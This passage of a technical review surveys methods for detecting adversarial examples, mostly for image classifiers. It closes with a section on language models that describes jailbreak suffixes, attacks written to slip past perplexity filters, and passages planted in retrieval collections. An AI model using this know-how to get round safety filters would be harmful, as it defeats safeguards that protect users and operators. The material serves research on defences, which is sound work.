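These findings rest on two-dimensional plots made with t-SNE, which arranges points so that close neighbours stay close. It doesn't preserve distances or densities, and small gaps between groups can disappear. The plots make it plausible that many adversarial examples lie among clean ones, but we can't use them to estimate what share a given threshold would miss.

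### Testing a whole batch

A difference too small to detect in a single input may still be detectable in a large group. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used a two-sample test to check whether a set of clean images and a set of suspicious ones could come from the same distribution.

The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), can be calculated from a kernel $k$ that measures how similar two images are:

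$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

The bars denote averages over pairs. The first term compares clean images with each other, the second compares suspicious images with each other, and the third compares clean images with suspicious ones. If the average similarity is 0.50 within each set and 0.45 between them, the result is 0.50 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10. To find out whether chance could produce such a value, the test repeatedly mixes the two sets, draws two new sets at random and recalculates the result. It reports a difference if few of the recalculated values are as large as the original.

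Grosse and colleagues applied the test directly to pixels, with a Gaussian kernel. They counted an attack as confidently detected if the test found a difference in all 200 random batches. On MNIST, this required batches of 50 images for FGSM and 100 for JSMA. The test failed against an attack on decision trees that changed only one pixel on average.

Sorting the images by predicted label helped the test detect the decision-tree attack. When the test compared suspicious images only with training images of the class the model predicted, 50 images were enough to detect the attack, but it missed the attack when it compared them with images of their true class. An altered image may be hard to tell from digits in general and still be unusual for the class the model predicts.

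Harmless changes such as blurring can also make a batch differ greatly from the training data. On a related measure, the energy distance, blurred digits scored 1.02, the strongest FGSM attack scored 0.60, and unmodified test digits scored 0.11.

### Ten thousand images and no difference

Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attack. They found no significant difference between clean and adversarial images on MNIST with batches of 100, or on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000, the entire test set. They argued that statistical tests would have to change substantially to detect adversarial examples.

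A statistical test can miss a real difference between two distributions. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) attribute the test's earlier failure to distinguish adversarial from natural data to three weaknesses in how others had used it. They had used a Gaussian kernel, which was too limited, hadn't tuned the test for power (the probability of finding a difference that really exists), and had assumed that adversarial images are independent of one another, which may be false. Gao, Liu and colleagues replaced the kernel with one based on a neural network and corrected the other two weaknesses. They report that the test then distinguished adversarial from natural data.

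Grosse and colleagues argued that some difference must exist, because a classifier would otherwise label adversarial inputs correctly. A batch in which every image is misclassified does differ from one in which almost all are classified correctly. But the test has no access to the true labels, so it can detect this difference only if it also appears in the images.

Even a successful batch test may be of little use for judging a single input. Suppose adversarial images score, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation higher than clean ones. With 10,000 images in each set, the difference between the averages is about seven times its standard error, so a test would almost always detect it. But the AUC for single images would be 52.8%, hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues' result therefore supports the claim that adversarial data differ from clean data, but doesn't contradict the finding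 that individual adversarial images often look typical.

The choice of attack similarly affected detectors of single images. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that a detector network that takes a CIFAR-10 classifier's internal activations as input caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images. Against their own attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of clean images.

### Attack by attack

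*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) has the broadest comparison, with eight detectors tested on four datasets. The detectors included the 2017 combination of density and dropout uncertainty, LID, and the detection part of MagNet. MagNet compresses and reconstructs each image with autoencoders trained on clean data and rejects images that they reconstruct badly, so it approximately tests how far an image is from the manifold in pixel space.

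The table gives the percentage of adversarial CIFAR-10 images that each of these three detectors caught and, in brackets, the percentage of clean images it rejected. The limits for FGSM and PGD (L-infinity) are in brightness levels out of 255.

| Attack | Density and uncertainty | LID | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8 levels | 35.0 (7.3) | 53.0 (3.8) | 0.7 (0.8) |
| PGD, 8 levels | 92.3 (1.0) | 94.4 (1.8) | 0.6 (0.8) |
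| PGD, 16 levels | 99.9 (0.0) | 99.2 (0.3) | 0.7 (0.8) |
| PGD, L2 of 0.25 | 37.0 (6.8) | 30.5 (16.8) | 0.6 (0.8) |
| PGD, L2 of 0.3125 | 0.1 (0.1) | 51.8 (23.4) | 0.6 (0.8) |
| PGD, L2 of 0.5 | 55.0 (9.3) | 78.0 (17.7) | 0.7 (0.8) |
| Carlini-Wagner (L-infinity) | 21.1 (4.5) | 64.5 (20.6) | 13.2 (0.8) |
| DeepFool | 54.0 (1.4) | 63.6 (6.1) | 57.3 (0.8) |
| Average over 18 attacks | 46.3 (3.9) | 67.1 (10.0) | 10.1 (0.8) |

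The first two detectors had an advantage because Aldahdooh and colleagues trained and tested them on the same attack, one attack at a time. Density and uncertainty still missed more than half of the adversarial images on average. They did best against PGD with large perturbation limits, which probably pushes images far into the wrong class, as BIM-B does.

The detector caught 21.1% of the adversarial examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack, close to the maximum of 24.5% that Carlini and Wagner's comparison implies at the same false positive rate. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the attack took a different form and the detector also used uncertainty.

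The detector rejected only 0.1% of PGD images with an L2 limit of 0.3125, but this figure needs careful interpretation because it also rejected only 0.1% of clean images. Its logistic regression was trained on both clean and noisy images as harmless examples, so harmless images probably outnumbered adversarial ones by two to one. If the scores of the two groups overlap, such a regression makes the fewest mistakes by calling everything harmless. Results were better at both larger and smaller limits. That would make sense if changes of intermediate size place images among the wrong class's training images, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

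The figures in brackets also show how typical adversarial images look. If a detector rejects the same share of adversarial and clean images, the adversarial ones look as typical as clean ones at that threshold. This happened with MagNet on all five PGD attacks in the table. MagNet's reconstruction error worked only when the changes were large. It caught 3.1% of FGSM images when changes were limited to 16 levels, and all of them when the limit was 32. On MNIST, where clean backgrounds are almost perfectly uniform, it caught every FGSM image while rejecting 0.2% of clean ones.

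Carlini and Wagner found the same contrast with principal component analysis, which ranks directions in pixel space by how much the data vary along them. On MNIST, adversarial digits stood out in the last components, which mostly represent border pixels that are black in clean digits, but on CIFAR-10 they detected no difference. Adversarial photographs may well lie off the manifold, but these pixel-space measures didn't distinguish small departures from ordinary variation among clean photographs.

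Adversarial images sometimes looked more typical than clean ones. Feature squeezing, another of the eight detectors, simplifies an image, for instance by smoothing it, and rejects the image if the network's output changes too much. It rejected 5.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images but only 0.2% of PGD images with a limit of 16 levels.

NIC, a detector that learns what clean activations look like in each layer and how they change from one layer to the next, had the highest average detection rate on CIFAR-10, 78.7%, while rejecting 10.1% of clean images. It caught every PGD image with an L-infinity limit of 8 or 16 levels, but only 61.7% of the Carlini-Wagner images and 43.6% of FGSM images with a limit of 8. Examining more of the network improved detection, but NIC still accepted many adversarial images as typical.

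### Images made for another network

Aldahdooh and colleagues also computed attacks on a near-copy of the target network and used the resulting images against the original. For PGD with a limit of 16 levels, the detector that combines density and uncertainty caught 99.9% of the images computed on the target network itself, but only 0.3% of the transferred ones. LID's detection rate fell from 99.2% to 0.8%. For BIM with the same limit, both detectors' rates fell from over 98% to below 2%.

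According to Aldahdooh and colleagues, the transferred images have high density and low uncertainty in the target network. This could be because they overshoot less. An attack that uses the target's own gradients can push an image's features far beyond the wrong class. A change computed for another network probably moves them less far, so the image is more likely to end up among ordinary members of that class. The detectors had also been trained to recognise PGD images from examples that overshot.

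DeepFool shows the opposite pattern. Density and uncertainty caught 54.0% of its images when it attacked the target directly and 83.7% when it attacked the copy. DeepFool stops soon after crossing the copy's boundary, so its transferred images may barely cross the target's boundary and remain far from the wrong class's training data. With other attacks, an attacker who can't see the target network may still produce more typical-looking images than one who can, without trying to.

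## Do the detectors hold against an attacker who knows about them?

An attacker who knows about the detector can deliberately search for the typical-looking inputs that an attacker who ignores it sometimes produces by accident. The detector's robustness depends on how often this search succeeds and how much extra distortion it requires, because a change that people notice defeats the purpose of the attack.

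### Why the attacker's knowledge matters

An attacker who knows about the detector can still use any attack an unaware attacker could, so a defender can't expect the detector to do better against informed attackers than against unaware ones. Keeping the detector secret offers limited protection, because researchers publish their methods and an attacker can train a substitute.

Informed attacks also bear on whether adversarial inputs leave the data manifold. Feinman and colleagues treated atypical features as a property of adversarial examples, but the attacks they tested were not designed to produce typical ones. If an informed attacker can find an input that is close to a clean image, fools the classifier and still has typical features, then the atypical features in the earlier tests came from the choice of attack.

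Joe and colleagues concede that an attacker with complete access to a system is unrealistic, but they still test against one because it tests a defence more thoroughly. Attackers who imitate normal behaviour aren't new. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, point to work from 2002 and 2006 in which security researchers automatically modified attacks on computer systems until the attacks matched a system's normal profile.

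### The price of evasion in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against informed attackers and evaded all of them. By their count, five made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two were effective only on simple datasets. Since nearly every attack succeeded, the useful measure is the average L2 distortion that success required:

| Detector | Dataset | Without the detector | With the detector |
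|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial inputs | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the pixels | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Separate network that reads the activations | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The density detector nearly doubled the distortion the attack needed on MNIST, to a length of 3.81. That is equivalent to shifting every pixel by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Carlini and Wagner say people begin to notice the manipulation at this point. The attack still succeeded with equal distortion when the defender built the detector from 95% of the training images and the attacker had only the other 5%.

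The density detector gave no protection on CIFAR-10, because it scored most adversarial images as more typical than their originals even when the attack did not target it.

Dropout uncertainty did better, raising the distortion an attacker needed on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1. But that is equivalent to shifting every colour value by only five of the 255 brightness levels, which Carlini and Wagner call entirely imperceptible, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. They attribute the increase to the attacker having to fool many randomly thinned versions of the network at once, which is about as hard as fooling a network the attacker has never seen.

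Their first informed attack on dropout uncertainty failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. If they had stopped there, the detector would have looked moderately robust. A failed attack may therefore mean that the detector is good or that the attack is poor, and the same doubt applies to every later claim that a detector withstands informed attackers.

### Inputs with natural features in every layer

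After 2017, researchers increasingly tested their own detectors against informed attackers before publishing. According to Kaya and colleagues, a 2020 study by Tramèr and others showed that more determined attackers could still defeat many detectors that had passed such tests. These attackers concentrated on the assumption each defence depended on most, instead of attacking all its components.

Kaya and colleagues then tried one attack on many detectors without customizing it for any of them. It produces adversarial examples whose features in every layer of the network follow nearly the same distribution as those of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it fooled a 50-layer ResNet on 97% of images while changing no pixel value by more than 0.03.

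They tested four detectors that judge one image at a time. Earlier informed attacks had already beaten two of them, kernel density and the noise test from *The Odds are Odd*. The other two are I-Defender, which fits a mixture of bell curves to the last hidden layer's features for each class, and JTLA, which compares an image with its nearest neighbours in every layer. The table gives the percentage of clean images each detector must reject to catch 95% of the adversarial ones. A detector that guesses at random must reject 95%.

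| Detector | Ordinary PGD | Inputs with natural features |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 40 | 95 |
| I-Defender | 34 | 92 |
| Noise test | 56 | 88 |
| JTLA | 83 | 90 |

Against an attacker who knew about the detectors, the density detector's performance fell to chance, and the others fell nearly that far. None was practical even against ordinary PGD, because the best one had to reject a third of clean images.

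The attack also largely defeated the improved batch test by Gao and colleagues, who had claimed it was secure against an informed attacker. Given 50 images from an ordinary attack, the test always found a difference from clean data. Given 300 of the new images, it found one in only 6% of trials, about the rate expected for clean images. The new images still don't match clean data perfectly, since the test found a difference in 78% of trials when it had 1,000 adversarial images for tuning and another 1,000 for testing.

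These results undermine the feature-density and class-typicality claims more directly than any test in which the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Almost every CIFAR-10 image in the experiment had a misclassified image within 0.03 of it whose features looked ordinary. A slight difference remained, but detecting it reliably took a thousand or more examples, so it is not useful for judging a single input.

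Keeping the network secret helped the defender. When the attacker had to work with a different copy of the network, the success rate fell to 46%, and a batch test on the most revealing layer caught sets of 100 images 84% of the time. Adversarial training also helped, by making the classifier itself harder to fool. Even when the attacker had full access to the adversarially trained network, changes of up to 0.03 succeeded for only 42% of images.

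LID and Mahalanobis distance did no better against informed attackers. Joe and colleagues set each detector to reject 1% of clean images and allowed changes of up to 0.03 on CIFAR-10. When the attacker could choose any wrong class, the attack's success rate rounded to 100% against both detectors. Mahalanobis distance held up best when the attacker could change only 20 pixels, but the attack still succeeded on 76% of images.

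### Compressing the clean features

One response is to train the classifier so that clean images occupy less of the feature space, which gives an attacker a smaller region to aim for. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and colleagues, 2017) does this with a training method called reverse cross-entropy.

Ordinary training rewards a network for giving the correct class a high probability, regardless of how the rest is divided. A network that gives "3" a probability of 90% might give the other 10% entirely to "5" or spread it over all nine wrong classes. Reverse cross-entropy first trains a network to give the correct class zero probability and each of the others one ninth. It then flips the sign of every logit, so the class with the lowest score becomes the one with the highest. The final network predicts the correct class and gives the nine wrong ones almost equal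 probabilities.

If an attacker preserves this equality among the nine wrong classes, raising one to the probability of the correct class raises the other eight as well. Every class then has a probability of 10%, which a confidence threshold would easily catch. An attacker can instead break the equality, but the resulting inputs leave the thin region where clean features gather, and Pang and colleagues rely on the kernel density detector to catch them.

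Networks trained with the new method classified clean images about as well as ordinary networks did. The new training raised the density detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 from 75.4% to 91.8% against high-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples from an attacker unaware of the detector.

They report distortion for informed attackers on a scale of their own. Converted to L2 length, the average distortion rose from 1.9 to 3.5 on MNIST and from 0.27 to 0.85 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that an attacker needs "macroscopic noises" that a person could easily spot. That is plausible for MNIST, but 0.85 is less than the 1.1 that Carlini and Wagner found imperceptible on CIFAR-10.

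Pang and colleagues also found that 77% of these adversarial examples on MNIST and 12% on CIFAR-10 had a lower density than the median training image. The other 88% on CIFAR-10 looked more typical than half of the training data. The detector might still miss many of the examples below the median, because a threshold there would reject about half of all clean images, and any practical threshold is much lower.

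Attackers without access to the classifier did worse. Fewer than 15% of the CIFAR-10 examples made for a 32-layer network also fooled a 56-layer one.

### Separating the adversarial clusters

Joe and colleagues trained a network to place adversarial inputs in their own cluster, centred at the origin of feature space. Each ordinary class also has a fixed centre. During training, an informed attack repeatedly targets the current network and its detector. Attacked images that get past both are relabelled as members of the adversarial cluster, and the rest keep their original labels. The finished detector rejects any input too far from the centre of its predicted class.

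The detection threshold rejected 1% of clean images. The informed PGD attacks ran for 1,000 steps, and tests showed that longer runs were barely more successful. The table gives the attacks' success rates in per cent when the attacker could aim for any wrong class. The last column is for an adversarially trained network that rejects inputs it classifies with low confidence.

| Dataset and limit on the change | Separated clusters | Adversarial training |
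|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.4 | 51 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.03 | 40 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.06 | 61 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 1 | 48 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10, L1 of 50 | 72 | 98 |

L1, in the last row, is the sum of the changes to all pixel values. The method did only slightly better than adversarial training against changes of the kind and size used in training. Its advantage was mainly against larger changes and other kinds of change. The attacker's worst-case success rate was 51% on MNIST and 72% on CIFAR-10, so even with this method an informed attacker usually succeeds on colour photographs. The improvements of up to 45% and 27% that the abstract claims are relative reductions from success rates well over 90%.

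Learning to resist attacks probably explains much of the benefit. When Joe and colleagues dropped the extra cluster and gave every attacked image its original label, the attacker's worst-case success rate rose to 85% on MNIST and 94% on CIFAR-10. Separating the clusters therefore helps beyond ordinary adversarial training, although the version without the extra cluster did considerably better on MNIST when the attacker could change at most 25 pixels. All these figures come from the detector's inventors, who took more care over their informed attack than most.

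### MeetSafe

MeetSafe, a detector from 2025, combines three scores. The first measures the local density of selected hidden features, the second how much the network's output changes after the image is simplified, and the third uses directions in which clean images hardly vary. MeetSafe fits a mixture of bell curves to the scores of clean images and rejects inputs beyond the 90th percentile, so it also rejects about 10% of clean images.

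Its developers allowed an informed Carlini-Wagner attack to make changes of L2 length up to 5. They report a detection accuracy of 74.5% for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, 89.6% for another network on the same dataset and 98.9% on MNIST. On STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs, accuracy was between 54% and 62%. These figures average performance on clean and attacked images, so a detector that accepts 90% of clean images and catches no attacks still scores 45%. An attack also counts as a failure if the classifier still gives the right answer.

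MeetSafe's results suggest that the informed attack was weak. On MNIST, MeetSafe scored 95.8% against attackers who ignored it and 98.9% against those who knew about it. For the second CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 80.3% and 89.6%. An attacker who knows about a detector can still ignore it, so an informed attack that does worse than an uninformed one has failed to find successful inputs that exist. The developers offer an explanation for similar results with other detectors, but that doesn't make the attack a stronger test.

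The same experiments include a partial independent test of Pang and colleagues' method. Against the informed attack, a network trained with reverse cross-entropy and protected by density and dropout uncertainty had a detection accuracy of 91.2% on MNIST but only 48.9% on CIFAR-10, where it caught almost nothing. The distortion limit of 5 is far above the 0.85 that Pang and colleagues measured, so the failure on CIFAR-10 doesn't contradict their figures. Low accuracy on clean images may be a bigger problem in practice. With 200 classes instead of ten, the network trained this way classified only 3% of clean images correctly, compared with 58% for an ordinary network.

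### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Researchers turned to detection because classifying adversarial examples correctly was difficult, and rejecting an input seemed easier than labelling it. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two tasks are closely linked.

A detector and its classifier are together robust at distance ε for a clean image if they accept the image and label it correctly, and if they either reject or correctly label every altered version within ε. They may reject any number of altered versions, including harmless ones. The theorem states that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at distance ε/2.

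To see why, suppose the detector is robust for a picture of a 5 when no pixel changes by more than 8 brightness levels. An attacker changes each pixel by up to 4 levels. The new classifier must identify the digit from the altered picture alone.

1. It searches all pictures within 4 levels of the one it received and runs the detector on each.
2. The original 5 is among them, because the attacker moved it by at most 4 levels. The detector accepts the original, so the search always finds at least one accepted picture.
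3. Any other accepted picture is within 4 levels of the altered one, which is within 4 levels of the original. It is therefore within 8 levels of the original.
4. Within 8 levels, the detector accepts a picture only if its label is correct. So every accepted picture has the label "5", and the classifier can return the label of the first one it finds.

If the detector is robust in this sense for 80% of images, the classifier correctly classifies at least those same images under attack. The classifier also needs no more training data than the detector.

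Nobody could run this classifier, because it would have to search too many images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and letting each move by up to 4 levels in either direction gives $9^{3072}$ candidates. Tramèr proposes using the classifier to check published claims. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any that researchers have built, the results are suspect.

He applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the state of the art. Given the record of informed attacks, the inventors are more likely to have overestimated their detectors than to have solved a much harder problem without noticing.

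The check also applies to the two newer detectors. Joe and colleagues' network classified 84% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and an informed attack with a limit of 0.06 succeeded on 61% of the images it could attack. About a third of all images therefore withstood the attack, which implies that some classifier could get a third of images right under attack at a limit of 0.03. The best adversarially trained networks already do better than that, so the check gives no reason to doubt the claim.

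MeetSafe's claim is much stronger. If clean and attacked images count equally, an accuracy of 89.6% means the detector handles at least 79% of images correctly both before and after the attack. Taken at face value, this implies that a CIFAR-10 classifier can be right on 79% of images after any change with an L2 length of up to 2.5. In Stutz and colleagues' tests, the best of five defences got 52% of its accepted answers wrong at a length of 2, even though it could reject inputs. Those tests date from 2019, but the gap adds to the doubts about MeetSafe's informed attack.

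### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection. Tramèr also proves the reverse reduction, in which a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, though again an inefficient one. The detector accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same label everywhere within ε/2 of it. If an attacker alters an image of a 5 by up to ε, the point halfway between the original and the altered image is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that point "5", so the detector can accept the altered image only as a 5. Progress in robust classification would therefore bring progress in detection, at least in principle.

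Halving the distance also leaves room for a detector to be robust at 8 brightness levels even if the best possible classifier is robust only at 4.

Detection has more room to be easier than robust classification when computation is limited. The theorem covers only what is possible with unlimited computation, so a fast detector could exist even if every equally robust classifier were too slow to use. In a talk on the paper, Tramèr lists detection among several supposedly easier versions of robust classification and asks whether they are truly easier, which his theorem doesn't settle for detection when computation is limited.

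Finally, the theorem applies only to detectors that are claimed to withstand every change within a given distance. It does not rule out a detector that reliably catches attackers who are unaware of it, or one that makes evasion harder without preventing it.

### What a credible test reports

Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector's accuracy means little on its own. Suppose half of the inputs are adversarial. A detector that catches 20% of them and rejects no clean inputs has an accuracy of 60%, and so does one that catches 90% and rejects 70% of clean inputs. The first might be worth using, but the second is useless in almost any application. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

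On MNIST, Joe and colleagues' detector averaged an AUC of 98% against the informed attack with a limit of 0.4, but the attack still succeeded on 51% of images when the detector rejected 1% of clean images. MeetSafe's threshold rejects about ten times as many clean inputs, so its results aren't directly comparable.

The attack needs as much scrutiny as the detector. Catching FGSM and JSMA proves little, because most detectors that catch them fail against stronger attacks. A test should include an attack that uses knowledge of the detector, run it until further steps stop helping, and show that it does at least as well as the same attack without that knowledge. It should also cover kinds of input change that the defender didn't train on, because adversarial training did worst on those in Joe and colleagues' comparison.

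The most informative single figure is the share of correctly classified clean images that an informed attacker can alter so that the classifier gets them wrong and the detector accepts them. A paper should report this figure with the detector's false positive rate fixed at 1% or less, for several distortion limits, and on a dataset harder than MNIST.

Other researchers also need to be able to repeat the attack and improve on it. When Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors in 2017, they couldn't get the code for seven of them, even after asking, and had to rebuild those seven themselves.

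## Do the findings carry over to text and to models that join images with text?

Almost every result so far comes from image classifiers, where an attacker can change each pixel by a tiny amount. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so the smallest possible change in text is to swap, add or delete one token. Text also has no natural counterpart to L2 distortion. Replacing "good" with "decent" and replacing it with "bad" both change one word, but only the second reverses the meaning.

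Attacks on text classifiers usually swap words for near-synonyms until the label changes, and use a separate model to check that the meaning stays roughly the same. The altered texts are adversarial examples in the sense used so far. Many attacks on chatbots instead append a string, called an adversarial suffix, that makes the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The suffix needn't be short or inconspicuous. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) points out that people don't check what goes into a language model, so attackers gain little by hiding their changes. On MNIST, evading a density detector took changes that people begin to notice, but this hardly hinders an attacker if nobody checks the input.

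### A density score for altered sentences

*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) adapted the Mahalanobis idea to text. For each class, the detector fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features that a text classifier, such as one based on the language model BERT, computes for the training texts. It rejects any text whose features have a low likelihood.

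BERT has 768 features, and in some directions the training texts barely vary, with variances of around $10^{-12}$. Because the Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, a meaningless shift of 0.001 in such a direction adds a million to the squared distance. Yoo and colleagues therefore first keep only the 100 directions with the most variation, using kernel principal component analysis, which, unlike the standard version, can follow curved patterns.

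Outliers cause a second problem. Suppose nine reviews have values between −1 and 1 on some feature, with a mean of 0, and a tenth has a value of 20. The tenth moves the mean to 2 and raises the variance from about 1 or less to about 40, so an altered review with a value of 5 looks ordinary. To avoid this, the detector uses the minimum covariance determinant. This method searches for the subset of training texts, by default just over half, whose distribution takes up the least volume, then estimates the mean and covariance from that subset.

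This robust density score had the best AUC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. In the other, it reached 86.6%, slightly below the 86.7% of a detector that looks for rare words. The table gives results for BERT against TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms. Each cell shows the AUC and, in brackets, the percentage of altered texts caught at a false positive rate of 10%.

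| Score | IMDB (film reviews) | AG-News (headlines) | SST-2 (short review sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 76.9 (48.7) | 91.0 (75.7) | 73.1 (31.7) |
| Rare words | 87.1 (84.6) | 84.2 (82.4) | 73.6 (60.8) |
| Ordinary bell curves | 94.5 (86.3) | 93.5 (77.8) | 79.8 (33.3) |
| Robust density | 97.7 (96.6) | 96.9 (95.8) | 87.7 (66.1) |

The score works less well on SST-2, where the median text has only 16 words. A false positive rate of 10% is also ten times the rate Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting, and a service that rejected one in ten ordinary reviews would be left with a biased sample.

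These attacks stopped at the decision boundary, like a Carlini-Wagner attack with κ at zero. Yoo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the detector works but not its parameters, and who keeps swapping words to bring the features closer to the wrong class. The AUC on IMDB fell from 97.7% to 94.7% for BERT under TextFooler, and from 97.2% to 92.0% for RoBERTa, a related model, under another attack. Both drops are small compared with those on CIFAR-10.

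Yoo and colleagues concede that an attacker with full access to the model can easily evade the detector by attacking the likelihood score directly. But the resulting texts had more grammatical errors and strayed further from the original meaning. In this respect text resembles MNIST more than CIFAR-10, where changes that evaded detection remained invisible.

### Perplexity as density

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, as a PixelCNN does for colour values. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text, so a language model is a density estimate over strings. Perplexity converts this product into an average per token:

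$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt above a threshold.

Averaging can hide a short attack in a long prompt. If 200 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 10 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 19. A windowed filter avoids this by splitting the prompt into short stretches and using the highest perplexity among them.

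In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested both filters on suffixes made by greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that searches token by token and usually produces gibberish. The filters caught practically all of them. Across five models, the basic filter also wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter 8.9%. They call blocking one harmless query in ten untenable.

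Jain and colleagues also added perplexity to the attack's objective. The new suffixes almost always passed the basic filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one, and they worked hardly better than no suffix. The text attacks of 2023 could not satisfy two goals at once, as image attacks can by adjusting thousands of continuous values. Jain and colleagues left open whether text was easier to defend or the attacks were poor.

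*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) supports the second explanation. It uses a deliberately simple test, in which a defence succeeds if the model never outputs the word "purple". A perplexity filter perfectly separated ordinary adversarial suffixes from natural prompts, but attackers who knew about the filter found suffixes that lowered perplexity well below that of natural prompts.

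### Fluent attacks

Many newer attacks produce readable text from the start. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a median perplexity of 23 for its suffixes, compared with 29,885 for GCG. Measurements from 2026 show that this weakens the filters.

*Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) set a filter's threshold for a 1% false positive rate on 735 real user prompts. The filter flagged every gibberish prompt but missed a third of the fluent ones. It may have caught the rest because of errors such as invented product names and unfinished sentences, so a better writing model could probably get more prompts past it. The threshold is imprecise because only about seven of the 735 real prompts lie above it.

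In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences against rephrased harmful requests, the perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds. Of those records, 346 were successful attacks.

Attackers can also plant passages in the documents a language model searches before answering. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested perplexity as a way to detect such passages in three collections, with AUCs of 54.8%, 76.0% and 19.7%. The lowest AUC came from financial texts, where the planted passages had an average perplexity of 11.4 and the genuine ones 20.1. Flagging low perplexity instead of high would have caught more attacks there, just as reversing the confidence rule would have for PGD on CIFAR-10, but it would also have penalised the most readable genuine passages.

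Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, and a clearly written harmful request is as predictable as a harmless one. High density under a model of all text is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is safe. Low density doesn't prove an attack either, because computer code, web addresses and rare languages can also be hard to predict.

In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) looked for a signal that could detect adversarial prompts when overall perplexity could not. They collected 1,012 prompts with adversarial suffixes from five attacks and matched them with 1,012 harmless prompts of similar perplexity. Because of this matching, whole-prompt perplexity performed near chance, with an AUC of 46% to 51% on six models. The best windowed filter for each model, which scores short stretches of the prompt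 separately, still reached 77% to 91%, so the adversarial prompts were easier to detect from short stretches than from the prompt as a whole.

Their own detector follows the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy. It subtracts the typical entropy of the operator's fixed instructions and divides by their typical spread, which gives a standardized value $Z_t$ for each token. Then it keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

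$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

If $Z_t$ alternates between +1 and −1, the total never exceeds 1. If $Z_t$ stays at +0.5 for 20 tokens, the total reaches 10 and can trigger an alarm, although no single token looks unusual.

This detector had an AUC of 82% to 91%, at least as high as the best windowed filter's on five of the six models. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the same running total worked better with each token's improbability than with entropy (91.8% against 87.8%). The gain therefore comes mainly from adding up small deviations, and density remains useful if the detector measures it in the right place. But the threshold that worked best overall on that model caught roughly 84% of attacks and rejected roughly 22% of harmless prompts, judging by the reported precision and F1 score (a combined measure of precision and true positive rate). The harmless prompts were deliberately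 hard, so ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms.

### GeoDetect

Models that join images with text usually turn both into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP, a widely used example, learns to place an image close to its caption in a shared space. Others, such as ALBEF, also merge the two embeddings into a joint one. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied four familiar scores to these embeddings: LID, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density and the average distance to the nearest clean neighbours.

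They argue that adversarial embeddings leave the manifold of clean ones. They assume that clean embeddings lie close to a manifold, that clean and adversarial embeddings both follow bell-shaped distributions, and that the clean ones vary much more in some directions than in others. When they checked the last assumption, they found the variation was more uneven than in an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

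The first lemma treats an attack as an attempt to make embeddings as different as possible from the clean distribution. Real attackers want a wrong answer, so this assumption already contains much of the conclusion. The lemma gives the best adversarial embedding as

$$z' = \lambda(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} z$$

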